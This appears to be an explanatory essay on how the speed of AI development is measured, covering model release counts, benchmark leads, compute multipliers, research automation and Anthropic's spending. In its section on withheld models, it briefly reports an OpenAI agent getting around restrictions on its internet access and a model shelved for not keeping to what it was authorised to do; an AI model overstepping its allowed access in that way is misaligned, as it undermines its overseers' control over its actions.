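# How the speed of AI development is measured, from release dates to automated research

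## What the speed of AI development means and what can be observed

The speed of AI development is the rate at which the capabilities of AI systems improve over calendar time. Forecasters can't measure it directly, so they infer it from what developers spend, when they release models, how those models score on tests and, since about 2025, how much of their own research developers hand over to AI. The rate matters because it determines how long people have to notice a new capability and react to it. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Builds AI* that faster progress would leave less time for many people, including researchers, executives, policymakers and the public. Their report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University.

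### Level, rate and acceleration

A level is how capable models are at a given moment. Development speed is a rate, which is how much the level rises in a year. Development accelerates when that rate rises. Suppose an index of capability stands at 100, then gains 15 points in one year and 30 in the next. The level has risen from 100 to 145, and the rate from 15 points a year to 30. The acceleration factor is the present rate divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, which here is 2. Thomas uses the same 15 and 30 in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* to explain a published figure about Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He warns that such a factor gives neither the time each team saves nor the date of the next release.

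The choice of earlier period can greatly change the factor. If an index gained 10 points a year, then 15, then 30, the factor is 2 against the middle period and 3 against the first. A factor of 2 also does not mean that the rate is still rising. The index could gain a constant 30 points a year for the next decade and still have twice the middle period's rate.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version, which also covers models it has not released. It is usually abbreviated AECI, as in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Another common scale is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would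 take a skilled human.

Impressions are a poor way to measure the speed of AI development. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a bystander who watches one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another, a few minutes later, at 300. The difference is enormous to anyone inside the car, but the bystander may notice only that both were very fast.

### How a model is made, and who can see it

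A model goes through roughly six stages, which overlap because a company is usually trying out ideas for the next model while it tests the current one.

Work on a model starts with ideas about what might improve it and a choice of which to try first. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and found that this high-level planning takes relatively little of their time but is crucial to a project's productivity. Outsiders see only the ideas that a company publishes, not its full list, which includes the ideas that failed.

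Researchers then test the ideas in small experiments. They write code, assemble a dataset, run the experiment, fix what breaks and work out what the result means. The computing power used for this is called experiment compute, as distinct from the computing power that trains the final model or serves customers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explained that AI companies own many more chips than they use to train their headline models. The rest are used for research, and sometimes for larger models that are not ready or that needed more than one attempt. His example was the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which said that training its V3 model cost about $6 million. Press reports, which Amodei could not confirm, said the company had 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. An outsider who saw only the training cost could easily underestimate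 the effort behind the model, and neither figure shows how many experiments the company ran or how many of them worked.

Pretraining is the large training run in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Outsiders can sometimes see the data centre, and for a few models they are given a cost, which they can only partly check. Amodei noted that outsiders could verify the size of DeepSeek's model but not the amount of text it had learned from. Engineers inside the company can watch the run and compare it with earlier ones, so they have some idea whether a new training method works long before anyone else does.

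Post-training follows pretraining and now includes a large element of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In early 2025, Amodei described this as a second stage on top of an ordinary pretrained model, and a cheap one at the time, since spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. This complicates counting models, because a new release may be an existing model with further training. DeepSeek released V3 and, about a month later, R1, which added the second stage to V3 and attracted far more public attention. Amodei thought R1 was much less interesting than V3 as engineering, and probably very cheap to produce once V3 existed. R1 is a variant, meaning a cheaper, faster, specialised or further-trained version of an existing model. A flagship model is one that belongs to the developer's most capable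 line at the time of release.

Next the company tests the model's abilities and safety, and often starts using it. A model that its developer uses but has not released is an internal model. Toner and colleagues heard at their workshop that researchers often begin using new models for their own work before the public gets them. Outsiders normally see test results only when the developer publishes them with the release. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. A plot of only public models over those months would omit these three points at its most recent end, where an acceleration would first appear.

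Release is the stage that everyone can see, and the release cadence is how often a developer, or a group of developers, makes new models public. But the wait before release varies. By the dates in Amodei's essay, Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet about two to five months before releasing it, while DeepSeek published V3 within weeks of training it. The wait could also grow. As Toner and colleagues point out, a company whose best model speeds up its own research has a reason to keep that model to itself for longer. Release dates would then be a worse measure of progress just when progress was fastest.

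AI developers have occasionally given outsiders access to information that the public cannot normally see. The most detailed example so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic shared metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's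 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Four kinds of signal

The available evidence falls into four groups. Inputs are the money, compute and staff that go into research. Activity is the research work itself, such as code, experiments and the hours that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) spend on it. Outputs are the results of that work, including test scores, efficiency gains and discoveries, and publications are the releases.

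| Kind | Signal | Who publishes it | Leads or lags capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Spending | Listed companies in their accounts; the press for the rest | Leads |
| Input | Computing power | Developers in part; outside estimators | Leads |
| Input | Research staff | Developers in part; outside estimators | Leads, until AI takes over research tasks |
| Activity | Share of code that AI writes | Developers, when they choose to | Lags the model that writes the code; leads the models it helps to build |
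| Activity | Experiments and agent hours | Developers, rarely | Leads |
| Output | Test scores of internal models | Developers, rarely | Moves with progress |
| Output | Test scores of released models | Developers and independent testers | Lags by the wait before release |
| Output | Efficiency gains | Developers, rarely; outside researchers, later | Moves with progress inside the company; lags outside it |
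| Output | Discoveries by AI systems | Developers and scientific journals | Lags |
| Publication | Releases and version numbers | Developers | Lags |

Inputs are a leading indicator because the chips have to arrive before a training run can start. They are also the easiest signals to overinterpret, since a company can spend a great deal and get little for it.

Whether a signal leads or lags depends on what it is used to predict. Test scores lag progress in capability, because a model must exist before it can be tested. They can lead the automation of research, because, as Toner and colleagues observe, a capability has to exist before anyone adopts it. Toner and colleagues class records of AI use inside companies as trailing evidence of automation, but those records show real work, which benchmarks mostly do not. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal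 how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. This seems right, but Anthropic decides which of its own evidence to release, and Toner and colleagues note that developers may share selectively to attract investment.

Staff numbers, one of the entries in the table, are hard to interpret on their own because a fall could accompany either slower or faster progress. While people do the research, more researchers should mean more progress. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), who propose fourteen metrics for companies and governments to track in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, would interpret a falling headcount as a possible sign that automation is increasing.

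### Compute multipliers and automated research

A compute multiplier is an improvement that reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a stated factor. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and after a 2x multiplier, a $5 million model does the same. He says that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of around 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally one of about 10x. Companies usually spend as much as before, or more, to train a better model.

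Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. A developer that triples its training compute and makes its training four times as efficient has raised its effective compute twelvefold.

None of these factors measures how many times more capable a model is, but some writers confuse the two. Hyperdimensional describes a fourfold multiplier as making a model "4 times better" for the same compute. By Amodei's definition, the model is only as good as one that used four times the compute, which is a much smaller claim. In his hypothetical example, each tenfold increase in spending raises a model's score on coding tasks by 20 percentage points, so a fourfold multiplier would raise it from 40% to about 52%.

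AI R&D automation means AI systems doing tasks in AI research and development that people used to do. It ranges from a chatbot that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that run the whole process. Definitions differ on which work counts as AI R&D. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better chips, while Owen leaves chip design out. Chan and colleagues include safety research, but Toner and colleagues restrict the term to work that improves capabilities. Any quoted percentage of research that AI now does therefore depends on which work is counted.

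Labour uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. An uplift of 3 means that a company's researchers achieve as much with AI as they would without it if they all worked three times as fast. It describes the researchers' work, not how fast the models improve.

### Three speed-ups that are easy to confuse

A claim that AI makes AI research several times faster could be about a single task, a researcher's work or overall progress, and the speedup can be very different for each.

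Task speed-ups are the easiest to find and tend to be the most impressive. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic account of how its security engineers give the error reports from an incident to Claude Code, the company's coding tool. This produces a speed-up of 3 on one kind of problem, which normally takes 10 to 15 minutes of manual scanning.

AI may help with only some of a researcher's work. Suppose she spends half her week on coding and AI makes her ten times faster at it. Her old week's work now takes 55% of a week, so she is about 1.8 times as fast overall. If coding took no time, she would still only be twice as fast. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a system brings diminishing returns because the other parts take as long as before.

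A researcher can gain somewhat more from AI by rearranging her week around the tasks it has made faster. METR (2026) accounts for this in a July note, which calculates a researcher's uplift from the coding speed-up, the share of time spent on coding before AI, and how well extra code can substitute for other work. But rearranging work also makes uplift harder to measure. One employee at the CSET workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, far more than he could have made himself. Comparing his time with the time a human would need to make all thousand without AI would give a huge speed-up, but the comparison would be misleading because he would never have attempted so many without AI. METR (2026) states in a May note that the uplift in the value of people's work is at least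 as large as the uplift on the tasks they did before AI, and no larger than the uplift on the tasks they do now. In a survey published the same month, METR (2026) therefore asked people about value and speed separately.

Overall progress depends on both researchers, who supply ideas and code, and the compute used to test those ideas in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes each as limiting the usefulness of the other, since researchers need compute to find out which ideas are good, and compute is useful only if researchers have experiments worth running. If everyone at a company worked twice as fast with the same number of chips, experiments would start to queue. Owen likewise cautioned that compute bottlenecks and diminishing returns might keep the automation of research tasks from speeding up whole projects. The acceleration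 factor combines every cause of faster progress, so it can reach 2 because AI is helping, because the company bought more chips, or both.

Researchers disagree about how much a gain in productivity speeds up overall AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling progress through AI assistance would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, whose title refers to Anthropic's Mythos model. It argues that progress would far more than double if the same researchers worked about 40 times as fast. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since the objection applies only if Anthropic's "productivity uplift" means something close to people working faster, and Redwood is not certain that it does.

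## Model releases: counts, intervals and changes of lead

People often cite frequent model releases as evidence that AI development is speeding up, but the rate depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI's website lists nine releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026. Five are launches of language models. The other four are an image generator, a voice model for outside developers, a wider roll-out of GPT-6 and free access for academic researchers. Only two of the five launches, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, introduced OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Over those 118 days, OpenAI averaged one release every 13 days if all nine count, every 24 days if only the language models count, and every 59 days if only those two count.

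### Counts of all releases and of flagships

The broadest count is Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which an AI research tool compiled at a user's request from another website's release tracker. The count covers every public frontier language model from ten large developers, whatever its size or price, but excludes image, audio and video models, fine-tuned versions and research checkpoints. The developers released 21 such models in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, and the average gap between releases fell from 17.4 days to 6.6 and then 4.3.

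The count kept rising, but its growth slowed. It rose by 162% in 2024 and by 53% in 2025. It reached 55 in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of about 94 for the full year, which would be 12% more than in 2025. Keenable does not check what its tool produces, so these figures are approximate at best.

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts only flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Models that a company launched on the same day count as one release. The paper lists 8 releases in 2023 (starting with GPT-4 in March), 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 by mid-July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. The 2026 pace is equivalent to about 43 releases a year, nearly 80% more than in 2025.

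So in 2026 one count had almost stopped growing while the other was growing fast. They may disagree partly because of which models Segreto counts as flagships, a term he does not define. He gives Anthropic an average gap between flagship releases of 55 days in 2025 and 29 in 2026. Epoch AI's release dates reproduce both numbers, but only if the flagships include the mid-size Sonnet models and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model. Counting only the models that were Anthropic's most capable when they came out, which include Sonnet 4.5, gives longer gaps of 68 days in 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, still a fall of about 40%.

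### Pooled gaps

Pooling several companies' releases can make them look faster when no company has sped up. Suppose three labs each release a model every 56 days. The average gap between releases across all three is 56/3, or about 19 days. If four more labs enter the market and release at the same pace, the average gap falls to 56/7, or 8 days, although no lab has changed its pace. The pooled rate is the sum of the labs' separate rates, so even a slow newcomer shortens the average gap.

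Segreto calls this the composition effect and thinks it explains most of the industry-wide fall. Judging by his own figures, though, it seems to explain little of the fall since 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from 103 days to 35, and Anthropic's from 116 to 29. Together, the two companies went from one release every 55 days to one every 16, which is 3.4 times as often. All seven labs together sped up by a factor of 3.6. Since OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing flagships throughout the period, new entrants can't be the main cause.

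A change in what companies choose to publish probably matters more. Segreto says labs used to save improvements for an annual flagship, then began to publish intermediate versions. A company can make that switch only once, which is a good reason to distrust his opening extrapolation that the industry will release a new frontier model every day by 2029. Segreto distrusts it too, and calls release frequency by itself "marketing noise".

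### Are only Anthropic and OpenAI speeding up?

On 19 June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, proposed using release dates to look for signs that AI is improving itself. He argued that if AI can do this even in a limited way, the companies that have such AI should release models and products more and more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other lab.

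SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim a day later by counting new flagship models and major version changes at five companies since the start of 2023. Its stated rule excludes point releases, which are small updates such as a move from version 5.1 to 5.2. Anthropic had 13 releases, 6 of them in the latest four quarters. The corresponding counts were 11 and 5 for OpenAI, 8 and 4 for Google, 7 and 0 for Meta, and 5 and 2 for DeepSeek. SwiftAlerts concluded that Mollick's pattern was real because Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate and OpenAI had more than doubled its own.

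Errors in SwiftAlerts' counts weaken its test. It can't have followed its own rule when it counted five OpenAI releases, because GPT-5 was the only OpenAI flagship with a new whole number in those four quarters. The count must include some of GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5. The zero for Meta is also wrong. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, with an ECI score of 154.6, close to the 155.1 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Segreto also wrongly reports that Meta released no frontier language model after April 2025. Google's rate also rose in the spring of 2026, but SwiftAlerts describes this as a catch-up and does not count it as acceleration. Because the yearly totals are so small, one more or one fewer release at a company could change the verdict.

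The pattern did not last either. OpenAI's releases came slightly further apart in the summer of 2026. Google, which had been considered one of the labs that were not speeding up, launched three models in nine days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Even a perfect count of releases would not show why they were coming faster. Self-improving AI might be the cause, but so might more money, better management or a decision to publish smaller updates, as SwiftAlerts acknowledges.

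Mollick had himself used a stricter rule a few weeks earlier. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic and OpenAI Accelerate Breakthrough Model Gains* (2026), his timeline of 30 May included only models that scored at least three points above their predecessors on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. This rule is better because it excludes most repackaging, but any such threshold rewards a company for saving up its progress. A four-point gain counts as a breakthrough if it comes in one release, but not if it is split evenly between two.

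### Changes of lead on the ECI

Another way to exclude minor releases is to count only models that beat every earlier model. Epoch AI did this with the ECI for models released between March 2023 and June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 leading models up to June 2026, and the median leader led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at 98 days.

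Shorter leads partly reflect closer competition. If five companies have equally capable models, the lead will change often, even if all of them are improving slowly. GPT-4 may have led for a year because OpenAI was far ahead of its competitors, so the length of its lead is weak evidence of how fast the industry was progressing.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but often the new leader came from the same company as the old one. On three of the seven dates in 2025 when a model set a record, OpenAI overtook itself, with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Two of those three were versions of models OpenAI already had.

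The number of records is also a poor guide to progress. The gain in a year is the number of records multiplied by the average gain per record, so splitting the same progress into twice as many releases doubles the records and leaves the gain unchanged. In Epoch's table, 2025 had more record dates than 2024 (seven against six) but a smaller gain (12.0 points against 16.9).

But this comparison depends heavily on where the year begins. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024, and it beat the previous record by 6.0 points, more than a third of that year's gain. The table below repeats the calculation with years that start on 17 December.

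| Period | Record dates | ECI gain | Gain per record date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2024 | 6 | 16.9 | 2.8 |
| Calendar year 2025 | 7 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| 17 December 2023 to 16 December 2024 | 5 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| 17 December 2024 to 16 December 2025 | 8 | 18.0 | 2.3 |

Moving the boundary by two weeks reverses the result, so that the year with more records also has more progress. The calendar-year comparison is therefore not good evidence that progress slowed in 2025, nor are the extra records good evidence that it accelerated. Epoch AI itself fits a straight line to the frontier from September 2024 onwards.

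The records differ widely in size. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.5 points, about a twelfth of o1's gain, yet each counts as one record. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 between 147.3 and 156.3 and GPT-5 Pro between 147.4 and 157.3, so it is far from certain that GPT-5 Pro was better. Epoch treats any increase as a change of lead, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. The scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch adds models and tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 missed the record by 0.3 points in June 2026, so a small revision could add an eighteenth leader.

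The measured frequency of records depends heavily on the index used. Keenable also tracked record-setting models, but on another site's index, and averaged the last five gaps between records. This average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The same calculation with Epoch's dates gives 58 days at the end of 2024, 48 at the end of 2025 and 40 in April 2026. Over 2025, records therefore became about nine times as frequent on the index Keenable used, but only about 1.2 times as frequent on Epoch's.

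### New flagships and variants

Sullivan (2026), a journalist writing for *Fast Company*, compared the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, in September 2026. Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of the year and every 26 days in the second half up to that point. OpenAI's interval rose from 46 days to 51. By his count, Anthropic had released eight flagships that year and OpenAI six, but the time between wholly new flagships had barely changed at either company. He argued that many of the extra releases repackaged an earlier flagship, often at a new price.

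The companies' release dates support his point and show that his headline figures include some of this repackaging. OpenAI's 51 days is the average of three gaps between releases. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, GPT-5.6 77 days later, GPT-6 Astra 56 days after that, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna another 19 days later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes Sol and Luna as faster and cheaper models trained with methods similar to Astra's. Without them, the average is about 67 days.

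Anthropic's figure depends just as much on which models are counted. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 105 days later, with Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in between. The four gaps average 26 days, which matches Sullivan's number. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes the model as performing close to the older Opus 4.8 at a lower price. If Sonnet 5 does not count as a flagship, the average is 35 days.

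Both companies kept releasing models after Sullivan wrote. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, then Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The next table counts models launched on the same day as one release and treats Fable as Anthropic's top line from June.

| Company and period in 2026 | All language-model launches | Mean gap | Launches of the most capable line | Mean gap |
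|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 9 June to 9 November | 8 | 22 days | 3 (Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2) | 77 days |
| OpenAI, 9 July to 17 November | 6 | 26 days | 3 (GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) | 66 days |

Including the variants makes both companies look roughly three times as fast.

OpenAI's flagships show no acceleration over a longer period either. The gaps between its main models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra were 98, 28, 84, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days. The first four average 65 days and the last three 69. (This leaves out GPT-5.3 Codex, a version specialised for coding.)

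Whether Anthropic sped up depends on which models are counted. The median gap between all its Claude models fell from 55 days in 2025 to 21 in 2026. Between models that were its most capable at launch, the median barely changed, from 66 days to 69, because two long gaps followed the short ones of the spring. If Opus 5.5 is also counted, the 2026 median is 45 days. The results differ partly because the pooling problem also occurs within a company. A company with more lines of models will release something more often even if no line has sped up, and Anthropic had three lines (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) until June 2026, when Fable became the fourth. The average gap between Opus versions fell from 93 days in mid-2025 to about 60 from then until September 2026. The next Haiku after version 4.5 came almost a year later.

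Version numbers do not reliably separate new flagships from variants. Sullivan considers Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, a wholly new flagship, and Opus 5.5 an example of repackaging. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) instead calls Opus 5.5 a major step up from Opus 5 and the first of a new family, although it rates the model level with Fable 5.1 on most work. Outsiders often can't tell which description is fairer without knowing how the company trained the model.

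Counting names can also count the same model twice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is open only to organisations Anthropic has approved. TecAdmin's table of releases by four companies between 9 and 18 November lists eight names for at most seven distinct models, which the companies launched on six days.

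Variants are still evidence of a kind of progress. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of AI agents, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5% of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test, for about a fifth of the cost. If OpenAI cut costs by making its models more efficient, the same methods may help it train a better flagship. But prices also depend on competition and on how much profit a company is willing to give up, so a price cut does not measure efficiency.

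### Why companies release more often

The analysts Sullivan consulted gave mostly commercial reasons for frequent releases. Arnal Dayaratna of the research firm IDC thinks that companies now understand better what the market wants and are under pressure from developers of open models. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner, another research firm, says that labs time their releases to keep market share, win business customers or shape what investors expect. Frequent releases also let a company show that its models are becoming better value.

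Price features heavily in release announcements. Anthropic advertised Opus 5.5 as costing 40% less to run than Opus 5. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates a saving of 25% on typical work compared with Fable 5, and *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) puts the saving over the previous Haiku at about 75%. Companies can have reason to launch a model to lower their prices or reach customers who can't afford their flagship, whether or not their research has sped up.

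Stock-market listings are another reason. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, told Sullivan that before listing, OpenAI and Anthropic must show that their spending produces repeated improvements, not just one breakthrough. A steady series of launches is an obvious way to do that. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November 2026 and the company's investor roadshow started the next day. The timing doesn't prove that the listing decided the release date, but someone at Anthropic very likely noticed how close the dates were.

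Rolfes also asked whether faster releases earn lasting revenue or only shorten each model's life. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, less than six months after releasing it. OpenAI says it will generally retire models that are two generations old to free computing power for newer ones.

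The alternative explanation is that AI has made the work faster. This is most plausible for post-training. A pretraining run can go only as fast as its chips, however many programmers work on it. Post-training requires people to build practice tasks, write the code that grades them, run tests and fix what goes wrong, and AI agents can do a growing share of this. Sullivan reports that researchers use AI to produce artificial training data, improve the software that manages training and write the code that defines a model. SwiftAlerts describes a loop that closes between releases, in which engineers use the current model's coding tool to build the systems that train and test its successor.

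If AI mainly shortens post-training, variants and further-trained versions should arrive faster, while newly pretrained flagships should arrive only as often as before. Anthropic's releases follow this pattern. But they would also follow it if the company had simply decided to sell more variants, so release dates can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

OpenAI's experience is some evidence against a simple link between automation and how often a company releases models. Before June 2026, its AI agents worked fewer total hours than its staff, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each human working day, according to figures Sullivan quotes. Over the same months, the gap between its releases grew from 46 days to 51. The agents may not have been doing work that speeds up releases, or something else may have delayed the releases, such as OpenAI's interruption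 of its training that summer.

### Withheld models and paused training

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably given up much of a several-month lead. Epoch's table lists an early version of Mythos Preview without a score. The ECI record therefore shows GPT-5.5 Pro in the lead from late April, though Anthropic may have had a better model then that most people couldn't use.

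The delay also distorts the intervals between Anthropic's releases. The company released Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 only 12 days later, the shortest gap between its flagships. That gap reflects when Anthropic decided to open its most capable line to the public, not how long it took to develop Fable 5.

Governments can also interfere with availability. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Anthropic had earlier pulled Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. A list of launch dates does not show these withdrawals.

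OpenAI kept releasing models while its development was paused, so its release dates alone would have made it look unusually busy. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that for two weeks in August it had suspended the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra six days later. In late September the company stopped training and most other use of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol within days.

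OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The public Astra line therefore goes straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, with 75 days between them. If OpenAI had released the finished model in mid-October, there would have been two gaps of about 42 and 33 days, and people would now be citing OpenAI's flagships as evidence of acceleration.

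Anthropic has since delayed a model at a much earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch's record partly supports him, since the median model has led the ECI for only about seven weeks.

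Some coverage confused the training delay with a delayed release. Lotz (2026) described it correctly in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but HotNews.ro reported in its headline that Anthropic was postponing the launch of new models (*Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*). Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks before the announcement. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic is separately holding back the general release of some newer models until it has better filters against misuse.

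Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait could slow development a little without moving any release date, because a model can be useful inside the company well before its launch. Fable 5.2, for example, helped Anthropic's engineers with large software migrations during testing.

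Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to continue. But the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably moved the date. Any effect on the release record won't appear until the model is due, which could be well into 2027. By then, a shorter post-training period or a longer wait before launch could have hidden it.

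## Spending, computing power and staff

Forecasters also look at the money, chips and people that go into AI research. Auditors check some of these figures, but much of the quoted spending is on things other than research.

### Capital spending by the cloud companies

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI capex for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times totaled the capex plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025.

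Only part of this capital expenditure (capex) pays for research. Axios notes that some of it goes on power contracts and data centre leases for later years, and some on maintaining existing systems. The cloud companies also rent computing power to customers and use it in their own products. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to someone other than the frontier developers, although AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year. Research spending could therefore grow much faster or much more slowly than capex.

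Outsiders don't know exactly how many chips each developer has either. Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. It estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million, based on the electrical capacity the company has disclosed for its data centres. For Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) gives only a range, about 1 million to 2.5 million, because it is unsure how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI products.

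### Anthropic's accounts

A developer's own spending is a closer measure of its research. The best source from any leading developer is now Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. US rules require such a filing to include audited annual accounts, but the third-quarter figures that Anthropic added on 2 November are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

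Computing power is Anthropic's biggest expense. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists fees to cloud providers, data centre rent, equipment leases and energy bills among the company's costs. The table combines revenue and operating losses from Daily Sabah and Rijo with compute costs from Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Operating expenses are revenue plus the operating loss. The third-quarter compute cost is calculated from the nine-month increase of $14.4 billion, or 329%.

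| Period | Compute and infrastructure | All operating expenses | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | $3.4 billion | about 70% |
| 2025 | $7.3 billion | $12.7 billion | 58% |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $17.0 billion | 53% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $9.8 billion | $17.5 billion | 56% |

The filing also provides a check on an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which used press reports to break down Anthropic's costs for 2025. According to awesomecapital (2026), a blog that relayed the result, Epoch estimated that compute made up $6.8 billion of a total of $9.7 billion. The compute figure was about 7% too low and the total about 23% too low, so compute appeared to be 70% of Anthropic's costs when it was really 58%. The estimate was therefore good for compute but poor for the remaining costs, including staff, which Epoch could not separate out.

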